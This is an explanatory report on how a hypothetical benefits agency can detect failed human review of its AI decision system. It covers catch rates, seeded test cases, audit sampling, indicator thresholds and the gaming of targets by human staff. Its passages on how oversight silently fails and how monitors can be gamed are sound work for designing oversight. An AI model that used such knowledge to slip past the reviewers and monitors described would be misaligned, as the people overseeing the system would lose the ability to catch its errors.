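# Monitoring Indicators That Reveal a Failed Control in a Deployed AI Decision System

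## AI decision systems, their controls, and how a control can fail unnoticed

An AI decision system consists of software that uses a learned model to make or recommend decisions about people, money or actions, together with the staff and rules around it. A learned model gets its behaviour from past examples rather than from hand-written rules. Banks use these systems to block suspicious card payments, hospitals to flag scans for a radiologist, and welfare agencies to recommend who should receive a benefit. The definition includes the staff and rules because the outcome depends on them. For example, two different teams of reviewers using the same model will have different final error rates.

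All these systems make mistakes, so the organisations that run them add controls, which are measures meant to prevent, catch or correct errors. For example, a bank may text a cardholder to ask whether a payment flagged by its software is genuine, or a rule may send every claim above a certain sum to a senior officer. The most familiar control is a person who looks at each recommendation before it takes effect. The term comes from auditing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) describes controls as policies and procedures that management establishes. Together, they should give reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that an organisation will meet its objectives.

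A control has failed when it no longer does what the organisation claims it does, whether or not anyone has noticed harm. If a cardholder has changed phone numbers, the bank's text message has already failed for that customer, perhaps months before a thief uses the card. To find the failure, the bank needs an indicator, which is a measured quantity compared with a threshold set in advance, so that crossing the threshold counts as evidence against a stated claim. The bank could use the share of messages that cardholders answer within an hour, but not the number of messages sent, because that number would be the same even if every phone number on file were wrong.

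### A benefits agency and its reviewers

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a month. An AI recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a caseworker reviews every recommendation and may change it. The AI is wrong on 400 claims, or 4%. That rate is low compared with those reported for real programmes. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimated error rates of 20 to 40% in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system, and reports that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect.

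Each claim can end in one of four ways, since the AI is either right or wrong and the caseworker either changes its recommendation or leaves it. When the review works as it should, a month looks like this:

| | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 280 (error corrected) | 120 (error missed) | 400 |
| AI right | 96 (correct output spoiled) | 9,504 (correct output kept) | 9,600 |
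| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, here 280 of 400, or 70%. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, here 96 of 9,600, or 1%. After review, 120 missed errors and 96 new ones remain, which makes 216 wrong decisions, or 2.16% of all claims. The caseworkers have reduced the number of wrong decisions by 46%, from 400 to 216.

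How often caseworkers override correct outputs matters as well as the catch rate, because the AI is right 24 times as often as it is wrong. If they still caught 70% of the AI's errors but overrode 2.9% of its correct outputs, they would create as many errors as they removed, and the agency would be paying for a review that didn't reduce the total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, likewise argues that an exam rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors a candidate catches.

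Psychologists have a standard way of keeping the two rates apart. Signal detection theory treats the reviewer as someone trying to pick out a signal (an AI error) from noise (the ordinary oddities of a correct case). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Write H for the catch rate and F for the false override rate. The theory then gives two quantities:

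$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion c measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding an output, and a positive value means reluctance. The agency's caseworkers have a d′ of about 2.85 and a c of about 0.90, so they are good at telling wrong outputs from right ones but reluctant to override.

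Their reluctance is useful because caseworkers with the same d′ and a neutral criterion of zero would catch about 92% of the AI's errors but also wrongly change nearly 8% of its correct outputs. That would leave about 770 wrong decisions a month, almost twice as many as the AI makes alone. The calculation assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not hold for real caseworkers. Still, it separates two possible reasons for a lower catch rate: reviewers can no longer tell good outputs from bad, or they still can but have become more reluctant to act.

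The agency cannot fill in this whole table from its own records. Its software logs which recommendations caseworkers changed, so the agency can see from the bottom row that they changed 376 and left 9,624 alone. To separate the right recommendations from the wrong ones, it would need the correct answer for each claim, and if it already had those answers, it would not need the AI or the review.

### Four ways for the review to fail

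GAO groups control deficiencies into those of design, implementation and operation. A slightly different grouping is useful for AI decision systems, because many problems arise as time passes or the system changes. A control can be badly designed, it may not be carried out, it can weaken, or the system can change in ways the control doesn't cover.

A control can fail because it is badly designed. Suppose the caseworker's screen shows the AI's recommendation and an AI-written summary of the claim, but leaves out the payslips. If the model misreads a payslip, even a diligent caseworker has nothing to check the summary against. This is a design deficiency under GAO's test, which centres on whether people could operate the control exactly as designed and still miss its objective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore asks first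 whether the overseer has the right information. Reviewers also need authority. According to the framework, if they carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm, the organisation has only an illusion of human control.

A well-designed control can also fail because people don't carry it out. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* gives the example of an agency that has a cost-estimating policy but never communicates it to the offices that should follow it. In the benefits agency, the manual may require caseworkers to open every file, while a backlog leads them to approve claims in batches. Managers can unintentionally encourage this through productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, as Gaube and colleagues point out. The log of completed reviews doesn't reveal the problem, because caseworkers press the same button whether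 or not they read the file.

A review that weakens over time is harder to notice, because the caseworkers may be following the manual exactly. People who once decided claims from scratch now read recommendations, and they get less practice at the judgement the review depends on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the same concern about pathologists who work with diagnostic AI.

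The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Detecting tumours unaided is a different skill from catching an AI's mistakes, though a related one, and the report calls for more research. Still, the study suggests that a catch rate measured at launch can go out of date within a few months.

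Finally, a change in the system or the cases it handles can make human review fail even when the caseworkers are as careful and skilled as ever. Suppose the agency extends the AI to self-employed claimants, whose income arrives irregularly. The model now makes mistakes about which months to count, and the reviewers' checklist doesn't cover these mistakes because it was written for people with monthly wages. A new version of the model could have the same effect even if the claimants stayed the same. GAO tells managers that controls that worked before may not be effective under changed conditions, and that an agency should therefore reassess the risks and revise its controls before it launches a new programme or significantly changes an old one.

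The cause matters because a check that finds one of these failures can easily miss the others. A trial before launch can expose a missing payslip, and records of how long each file stayed open may expose batch approval. Neither would detect a loss of skill that began after the trial, or a checklist that caseworkers follow faithfully but that no longer fits the claims.

### Why the failure makes no noise

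A control can fail unnoticed if it is rarely needed. A driver notices soft brakes at once because they are used many times on every journey, but an airbag can be dead for years because it is needed only in a crash. Human review has the same weakness as the airbag, even though the agency's caseworkers perform it 10,000 times a month, because it can correct an error only when the AI is wrong, which is one claim in 25. On the other 24, a caseworker who studies the file and one who just clicks "accept" nearly always reach the same decision.

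Suppose every caseworker stops checking. Wrong decisions rise from 216 a month to 400. The number of claims decided stays the same and the waiting time probably falls, so a manager who watches output and speed will think the month went well. The number of recommendations that caseworkers change also drops, but a manager could attribute that to an improved model.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how human review can fail when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, work faster than people can review them. Repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until their review becomes reflexive, and this can go on long before any particular failure gets through. Months without incident make the problem worse, because staff and managers may take them as proof that the AI needs little checking.

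Tiredness and haste explain only part of this. People also show automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine against their own evidence. For example, a caseworker reads a payslip for £900, sees that the AI has recommended refusal based on an income of £1,900, and lets the refusal stand, assuming the AI must have taken something else into account. Bengio and colleagues report such effects in aviation and medical diagnosis, where people both act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine has failed to flag. The bias appears to vary in strength and duration with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions.

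Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what makes people more or less likely to correct an AI. They recruited 2,784 US residents online and asked each to check ten emissions figures from tables in company reports, with a suggested answer already filled in. They varied whether the early suggestions were right, whether participants who flagged an error had to supply the correct figure, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. Participants who had to supply the correction accepted more wrong suggestions, while the bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes mattered more than age or other demographic traits, and people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked automation.

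Reviewing ten items on a crowdworking site is very different from reviewing cases all year, so the size of these effects may not carry over to caseworkers. The effort result should still worry an agency. Many well-meaning managers would let caseworkers accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason for changing it, which adds work to the very act the control exists to produce. Caseworkers may also change recommendations that were correct. Beck and colleagues measured this "overcorrection" alongside "undercorrection", and they cite earlier research in which people who had watched an algorithm make a mistake came to distrust it even where it outperformed humans. A caseworker who has just seen the AI make a mistake may wrongly change several good recommendations in a row.

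### Finding out who was right

To fill in the missing parts of the four-way table, the agency needs to check decisions against a reference standard, meaning the best available judgement of the right answer. For a benefit claim, this might be the verdict of two experienced officers who work from the full file. They should not see what the AI recommended, or automation bias will affect the measurement. Similarly, Beck and colleagues point out that in data labelling, agreement between several people can overstate quality if the same AI suggestion influenced them all.

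A reference standard is fallible, and small faults in it matter when errors are rare. If the officers misjudge 1% of files at random, they will mark about 98 of the agency's 9,784 correct final decisions as wrong and about two of its 216 wrong decisions as correct. They will therefore count about 312 errors instead of 216.

Deciding all 10,000 claims twice would cost too much, so the agency examines a random sample, in which every claim is equally likely to be chosen. The sample can't be the claims a supervisor remembers or the first hundred on a Monday morning, because these may differ from the rest in ways nobody has recorded.

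A sample gives an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different one. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the estimate. Statisticians build it by a method which, if they drew fresh samples over and over, would produce a range containing the true value about 95 times in 100. For a proportion p found in a sample of n cases, the usual approximation is

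$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the officers re-decide 1,000 claims and find 22 wrong, or 2.2%. The interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The agency can conclude that its final error rate is probably below the AI's own 4%, but it can't tell whether the rate is 2.2% or 2.8%. A sample a quarter the size would give an interval twice as wide. The approximation breaks down when errors are very few. If the sample has none, the interval has zero width, even though the true error rate may be above zero. If 3% of all decisions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

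The catch rate is harder to estimate precisely than the error rate because only the AI's wrong outputs count towards it. A random sample of 1,000 claims will contain about 40 wrong outputs. If caseworkers corrected 28 of them, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 84%. An audit of this size could not reliably distinguish a true catch rate of 70% from one of 60%, which would mean 40 more missed errors over a full month.

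## Choosing indicators that could prove a control has failed

The benefits agency could report fifty numbers a month about its caseworkers' review, and most of them would look the same whether or not the review worked. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. Before launch they argue that a car is safe, and afterwards they need to notice if they were wrong. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, they write this argument as a safety case, which is a tree of claims. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom, which together support the top claim that the product is safe.

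The standard also requires safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator links a claim in the safety case to a metric observed on the real product. If the agency claims that caseworkers read every file, it could use the average review time, with a threshold of two minutes.

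Under UL 4600, a claim is false if its metric crosses the threshold, but not necessarily true otherwise. An average of 20 seconds per file refutes the claim that caseworkers read every file, because nobody reads 30 pages in that time. An average of four minutes fits the claim, but it also fits caseworkers who open a file and leave it unread. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) expresses this asymmetry as a formula, in which confidence in a claim grows slowly while the metric stays within the threshold and drops at once when the metric crosses it.

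Ratiu and colleagues also asked how a whole set of indicators could fail. They wrote out the argument that indicators keep a safety case valid and listed eleven claims that would undermine it. A safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and every indicator misses some violations of its claim. Nobody can know in advance that a warning will come early enough to act on. Engineers may not find the cause in time, and if they do, their remedy may not work.

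They propose eight meta-indicators, which monitor the indicators themselves, to detect such weaknesses. The most useful one for an agency detects harm that occurs while every lower-level indicator is normal. Suppose a welfare charity shows that the agency wrongly refused 30 self-employed claimants in a month when all its indicators were normal. The agency should correct the 30 decisions and also conclude that its indicators don't cover this kind of error. Another meta-indicator detects a backlog, in which a metric crosses its threshold again before staff have finished analysing the last crossing. Others detect crossings that nobody can explain, or that continue after a supposed repair. If a car maker has already restricted how its fleet operates and the crossings continue, it may have to take every vehicle off the road.

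Ratiu and colleagues proposed these checks without testing them on a real fleet. The check for unexpected harm also works only after someone has been harmed and the agency has heard about it.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts bad outcomes that have already happened, such as crashes or wrongly refused claims. A leading indicator measures something that tends to go wrong earlier, such as how often a car's fail-safe activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators on their own, because a manufacturer relying on them would learn about each danger from an accident.

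A company can also count the wrong outcomes. A refinery that counts injuries, for example, can prevent trips and falls while the risk of an explosion grows. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an expert panel pointed out that the company's safety indicators had not revealed how poorly it managed the hazards of the process itself, as Bellamy and Sol report in *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (2012). The Institution of Chemical Engineers warns that a company can't use the rate of injuries causing lost working time to detect whether such a problem is developing.

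*Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) is a guide that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote with the Chemical Industries Association. Its central rule, "dual assurance", is that every critical control gets both a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are carrying out the control's essential steps as intended. The lagging indicator shows whether the control achieved its purpose. A near miss counts as a failure even if nobody was hurt.

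The guide uses the example of a site with 160 tanks of liquid chemicals. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks from failed equipment. The leading indicators are the percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspectors test it and the percentage of repairs finished on time. HSE considered using the percentage of inspections completed on schedule, as companies often do, but rejected it because the test results are much closer to the desired outcome. The agency's log of completed reviews has the same weakness as the percentage of inspections completed.

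In this example, HSE limits each control to one lagging and two leading indicators, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. According to HSE, if the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is fine, the leading ones probably measure something too far from the control, such as how many staff have finished induction training. If the lagging indicator is poor even though the leading ones are fine, the control probably doesn't work.

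A benefits agency should apply both rules with care. Good lagging figures may be out of date, because a claimant refused in March may not complain until June. Good leading figures with poor outcomes can have several causes. The existing indicators may have missed something, so Ratiu and colleagues respond to this pattern by adding more low-level ones. The AI may also have got worse while the review works as well as before. If the AI were wrong on 1,000 claims a month instead of 400, caseworkers who still caught 70% of its errors and wrongly changed 1% of its correct outputs would leave 390 wrong decisions instead of 216.

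The word "leading" can also wrongly suggest that an indicator predicts failures. In their literature review for the Dutch public health institute RIVM, Bellamy and Sol describe a long controversy over which indicators should be called leading, and point out that all of them measure something that has already happened. IChemE also says that leading metrics don't predict the future. It is safer to treat a leading indicator as a measure of the control's present condition.

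### Missing guidance on what to measure

HSE wrote its guidance for chemical plants, and much less exists for organisations that run AI decision systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' monitoring difficulties for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, as NIST AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants in a larger meeting of the NIST AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

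"It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. The correct answers needed to check an AI's outputs often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Participants also said it was unclear what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. They worried about the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. The agency would be doing this if it monitored the number of completed reviews because its software already counts them.

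A larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature concerned how people work with AI. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected the subject, which includes human review. They recorded what participants chose to mention and did not survey organisations, so we can't tell from their work how common any of these difficulties is. They concentrated on generative AI but consider the ideas relevant to other kinds.

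### From a claim to an alarm

Without a standard list of indicators, the agency has to derive its own. It should start with a claim specific enough for measurements to disprove, such as "Caseworkers correct at least 70% of the AI's wrong recommendations and wrongly change at most 1% of its correct ones." "Human review ensures quality" is too vague because almost any result would be consistent with it.

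The agency then lists how the claim about the control could become false. The screen may leave out a document, caseworkers may approve claims in batches or lose skill, and new kinds of claims may arrive that the checklist doesn't cover. Caseworkers may also become too suspicious and wrongly override more correct recommendations. HSE advises involving staff at this stage because they know how a procedure deteriorates in practice.

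For each candidate metric, the agency should ask how differently it would read if the control worked and if it had failed. Doctors ask the same about diagnostic tests and express the answer as a likelihood ratio. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines this as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. For an alarm about a control, the ratio becomes

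$$LR = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{control has failed})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{control works})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the test is uninformative, as *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* notes. The further the ratio is above 1, the more an alarm should worry the agency.

Suppose many caseworkers have begun approving claims in batches, and the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 40%. The agency compares three possible alarms. One uses seeded cases, which contain a known error and which the agency places in the normal workflow to see whether caseworkers catch it.

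| Alarm in a given month | Chance if the review works | Chance if it has failed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log shows fewer than 99% of reviews completed | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Over 10% of acceptances come after less than a minute with the file open | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Caseworkers catch 27 or fewer of 50 seeded cases | 1.2% | 98% | 80 |

The percentages in the first two rows are invented estimates. Those in the last row follow from the binomial distribution, assuming caseworkers are equally likely to catch each seeded case and each catch is independent of the others. The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that caseworkers change, may not reveal a failed reviewer because a working one can have the same rate.

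Managers can use the likelihood ratio to work out how far to revise their opinion, because the odds of failure after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. If they think there is a 10% chance that the review has failed (odds of 1 to 9), an alarm about completed reviews leaves their estimate at 10%. An alarm about quick acceptances raises it to 57%, and one about seeded cases raises it to 90%.

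The same arithmetic shows that a month without an alarm from the seeded cases may be only weak evidence that the control is working. If the only failure managers consider is a fall to 40%, such a month reduces the chance of failure from 10% to about 0.2%. But if they fear a smaller fall, to 60%, the alarm would sound in only 23% of months, so a month without one reduces the chance from 10% to just 8%.

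A metric has a separate likelihood ratio for each way a control can fail. The time a file stays open is a good indicator of batch approval, but caseworkers whose screen lacks the payslips may spend as long as usual on each claim, so the ratio for that failure is close to 1.

To estimate how likely a metric reading is when the review works, the agency needs data from a period in which an independent check found the catch rate to be 70%. To estimate how likely the same reading is when the review has failed, it can ask a few officers to act out the failure on old claims, for example by accepting everything after a glance, and record the metric. Even a rough guess will usually expose a metric with a ratio near 1.

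The agency must then set the threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager who learns that caseworkers caught 26 seeded cases could choose a threshold of 25 to avoid an alarm. A higher threshold misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. If the alarm is triggered at 27 or fewer, the agency can expect a false alarm about once in seven years. Raising the threshold to 30 increases the chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate to 60% in any one month from 23% to 55%, but the agency can then expect a false alarm about once a year. HSE wants the management team, rather than the person who runs the control, to set the threshold so that managers decide when to intervene.

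The last step is to name the person who will act on what the indicators show. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" HSE sees little point in collecting the data if nobody follows up. The agency could give the job to its head of claims, with the authority to have a second officer check every refusal until the agency has found the cause. If the head of claims needs a committee's approval first, thousands more claims may pass through the review before anyone intervenes.

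### Indicators for the caseworker review

The procedure gives the agency the indicators below, two of which use the experienced officers' verdicts as the reference standard. In a sampled error audit, the officers re-decide a random sample of finished cases to estimate the error rate.

| Failure | Monthly indicator | Threshold | Data to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen leaves out evidence | Claims in which the AI used a document that the caseworker could not see | 1 or more | Documents the model read; documents on the screen |
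| Caseworkers approve without reading | Acceptances after less than a minute with the file open | Over 10% | Opening and closing time of each file; time of decision |
| Caseworkers lose skill | Seeded cases caught, out of 50 | 27 or fewer | Type of error in each seeded case; caseworker's decision |
| The system or the claims change | Claims of a type, or from a model version, that the last test of the review did not cover | Over 2% | Claim type; model version; contents of the last test |
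| Caseworkers become too suspicious | Wrong changes among 100 randomly chosen changes | 36 or more | AI's original recommendation; caseworker's change and reason; officers' verdict |
| Any failure that the other indicators miss | Wrong final decisions in an audit of 1,000 claims | 33 or more | Final decision; officers' verdict |

The audit of final decisions is the lagging indicator. To stay within HSE's limit, the agency can report the audit results to senior managers with two leading indicators, the seeded cases and the quick acceptances. The team that runs the software can watch for missing documents and untested claims, which a program can count. The officers can tell the caseworkers' supervisors about wrong changes.

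The last two thresholds depend on how many errors are normal when the review is working. In a healthy month, 96 of the caseworkers' 376 changes are wrong, so a sample of 100 changes should contain about 26 wrong ones. An audit of 1,000 final decisions should find about 22 errors if the officers judge every file correctly. If they misjudge 1% of files, they will count about 31, and a limit of 33 would cause frequent false alarms. The agency should therefore base the audit threshold on the number of errors the same officers counted while the review was working.

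If the audit crosses its threshold but the other five indicators do not cross theirs, this is the situation that Ratiu and colleagues' meta-indicator is meant to detect. The agency should check whether the AI's own error rate has risen and whether the seeded cases still resemble the AI's mistakes.

None of these indicators will work if the agency doesn't keep the data. Many case-management programs store only the current state of a claim. If a caseworker's decision overwrites the AI's recommendation, nobody can later tell whether the two differed. The agency should therefore save each recommendation before the caseworker sees it, and never edit that record. It should also log uneventful cases, because otherwise it could count quick acceptances but not calculate their share of the total. Each record needs the same claim number in every system because, as Rao and colleagues found, organisations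 struggle to join logs from different parts of their infrastructure. The seeded cases need a marker that caseworkers can't see.

These logs contain claimants' private details and track staff minute by minute, so the agency has to limit who can read them and for how long. Participants in the NIST workshops also raised this tension between monitoring and privacy.

A logging standard can make records consistent, but an agency still has to decide which claims about its controls the records should test. ISO/IEC's forthcoming *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common requirements and a shared information model for recording events in AI systems. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 and will support Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers record-keeping. The act will take full effect only in 2028,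 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### When an indicator becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control behaviour. If the agency pays a bonus for keeping quick acceptances below 10%, caseworkers can meet the target without reading the files, by opening each one, answering their email and then clicking "accept".

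The government wanted English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and from 2002 it published star ratings that depended heavily on this target. Chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. Inspectors discovered that one service had "corrected" times of over eight minutes to bring them below the limit (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). A reanalysis of the national data found such corrections in about a third of services.

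The analysts looked at the number of calls at each response time. Normally this number declines without a jump at the eight-minute limit, but some services had unusually many calls just below the limit and unusually few just above it. For these services, the analysts used the calls that took seven to eight minutes to predict how many should have taken eight to nine. Where they judged the jump significant, the actual number usually lay outside the 95% prediction interval.

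Altering recorded times improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings produced substantial improvements. But the 6% doesn't include any gains from reclassifying calls. Services could also decide for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category varied fivefold. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, although inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

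An organisation can also meet a target honestly and do harm elsewhere. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes eye clinics in Bristol that met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, an estimated 25 or more patients lost their sight over two years. Bevan and Hood argue that neither the government nor the public can tell from the reported figures alone whether such a case is a real success, a target met at the expense of care elsewhere, a target met in a way that defeats its purpose, or fabricated data.

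Bevan and Hamblin propose making assessment less predictable, having an independent body audit the data, and pairing each measure of process with one of outcome. If ambulances really arrive sooner, for example, more patients whose hearts have stopped should regain a pulse. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) responds to *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which studied how hospitals gamed a six-hour limit on emergency stays. Hamblin and Shuker criticize tight central targets for failing to restore trust in professionals, and propose that central agencies, local providers and patients agree on measures together.

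Agreeing on metrics with caseworkers would help the agency choose sensible ones, but it shouldn't let them set the thresholds for their own review, because they would have an interest in lenient ones. The other proposals are easy to adopt. The agency can vary the seeded cases and their timing, and have officers outside the claims department run the audit. It can also keep the indicators out of bonuses and appraisals, since it needs them to check whether the review works, not to rank caseworkers. The ambulance analysts' method would work on review times too, where a cluster of files open for 61 seconds would reveal that caseworkers were keeping them open just long enough to pass a one-minute threshold. Bellamy and Sol suggest a simpler test, which is to look for a new indicator when the current one is always on target.

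## Override rates: what they show and what they hide

The agency's six indicators do not include the override rate, although its software already records every recommendation that caseworkers change, so the agency could produce the rate at no extra cost. A low rate could mean that caseworkers approve everything without looking or that the AI rarely makes a mistake. A manager cannot tell which is true from the rate alone, because it depends on both the AI's performance and the caseworkers'.

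### Two opposite states with the same rate

Caseworkers override two kinds of recommendation: wrong ones, which they correct, and right ones, which they spoil. Write e for the AI's error rate and, as before, H for the catch rate and F for the false override rate. The AI is wrong on a share e of all claims, and caseworkers change a share H of those. It is right on the remaining 1 − e, and they change a share F of those. Adding the two gives

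$$\text{override rate} = eH + (1-e)F$$

For the agency, this is 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0376, or 376 overrides in 10,000 claims.

The right-hand side has three unknowns, and the log supplies only their combined result. Even if the agency knew that the AI was wrong on exactly 400 claims, 376 overrides would fit any catch rate from 0% to 94%. The false override rate also has far more influence on the total than the catch rate, because the AI is right so much more often than it is wrong. If the catch rate falls by ten percentage points, the agency sees 40 fewer overrides. If the false override rate rises by just one point, it sees 96 more. A modest increase in needless changes can therefore conceal a collapse in useful ones:

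| | Working review | Failed review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 400 | 280 (70%) | 40 (10%) |
| Correct outputs spoiled, out of 9,600 | 96 (1%) | 336 (3.5%) |
| Overrides | 376 | 376 |
| Wrong final decisions | 216 | 696 |

The failed reviewers miss 360 errors and add 336, so the agency makes 696 wrong decisions. Without reviewers, it would make only 400. The failed reviewers' sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5, compared with 2.85 for the working ones, so they can barely tell good recommendations from bad. If they reversed 376 claims at random, the agency would make about 746 wrong decisions, which is not much worse.

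This could happen if caseworkers changed a few recommendations on instinct after a manager complained that they never disagreed with the AI. It could also happen if they applied a checklist for monthly wages to self-employed people and changed income figures that the AI had calculated correctly.

When the decision is simply to pay or refuse, each right override removes one error and each wrong override adds one. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. (If the AI recommends an amount of money, a caseworker can also replace one wrong figure with another, so even more of the overrides may do no good.)

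Setting a target for the override rate makes it even less informative. Managers at one US insurer reportedly told staff to stay within 1% of an algorithm's prediction. Under such an order, a low override rate mostly shows that staff are doing what they were told.

### Comparing overrides with the AI's errors

The override rate is more useful when the agency also knows how often the AI is wrong. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing the two, because someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing its decisions.

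Comparing the number of overrides with the number of AI errors gives an upper limit on the catch rate, because each override can correct at most one error. If caseworkers make 100 overrides in a month with 400 AI errors, they have caught at most 25% of the errors, and fewer if some overrides were wrong. The claim that they catch 70% must be false if they made fewer than 280 overrides. It could still be false if they made 280 or more, as the failed reviewers show.

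The agency should estimate the AI's error rate from the officers' blind verdicts on a random sample. If it instead used the log and counted every override as an AI error and every acceptance as a correct output, it would report an AI error rate of 3.76% and a perfect catch rate in both columns of the table.

The estimate also has to be recent. Suppose a new model reduces the AI's errors from 400 a month to 100. Caseworkers who perform as well as before will now correct 70 errors and wrongly change 99 correct outputs, for a total of 169 overrides. If the model had not improved, the same total could mean that caseworkers were catching only 18% of errors. The agency would make 129 wrong decisions in the first situation and 423 in the second. A manager who wrongly assumes that the AI has improved could therefore miss a failed review. Relying on last year's error rate after the AI has improved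 could lead a manager to spend weeks investigating a review that still works.

The ceiling on the catch rate is uncertain because the number of AI errors is estimated from a sample. If the officers find 40 AI errors in a sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval is about 280 to 520 errors a month. With 169 overrides, the ceiling is between 33% and 60%, which is still low enough to refute the claim of 70%. With 376 overrides, it is between 72% and 100%, so the comparison can't refute the claim.

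### Checking whether the overrides were right

A more direct test is to have officers judge a sample of the overrides, as the agency already does with 100 a month. If the review has failed in the way the table describes, they should find about 89 wrong changes instead of the usual 26. The officers should not know which decision was the AI's and which was the caseworker's, or they might side with their colleague.

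Caseworkers can do well on this test while missing nearly all of the system's errors. If they corrected only the ten most obvious errors each month, every override would be right, but 390 errors would get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends also auditing a sample of the cases where caseworkers agreed with the system.

US bank supervisors have long treated overrides as evidence, mainly about the model. Banks use models to grant credit, value assets and estimate losses, and staff sometimes overrule the result. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the text in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance told banks to document overrides,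 evaluate the reasons for them and track how they performed. According to the guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed revision.

The agency's caseworkers whose oversight works consistently improve on the AI, so by this logic the agency should look for patterns in their 280 corrections and use them to fix the model. But the caseworkers whose oversight has failed make just as many overrides, and rebuilding the model to match those would make it worse. An organisation should therefore check whether its overrides are right before drawing conclusions from their number.

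The FDIC text also warns that people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. In an agency that praises managers for saving money, caseworkers might scrutinise recommendations to pay but accept recommendations to refuse with little checking. The total override rate would not reveal this, so the agency should count changes from "refuse" to "pay" separately from changes in the other direction.

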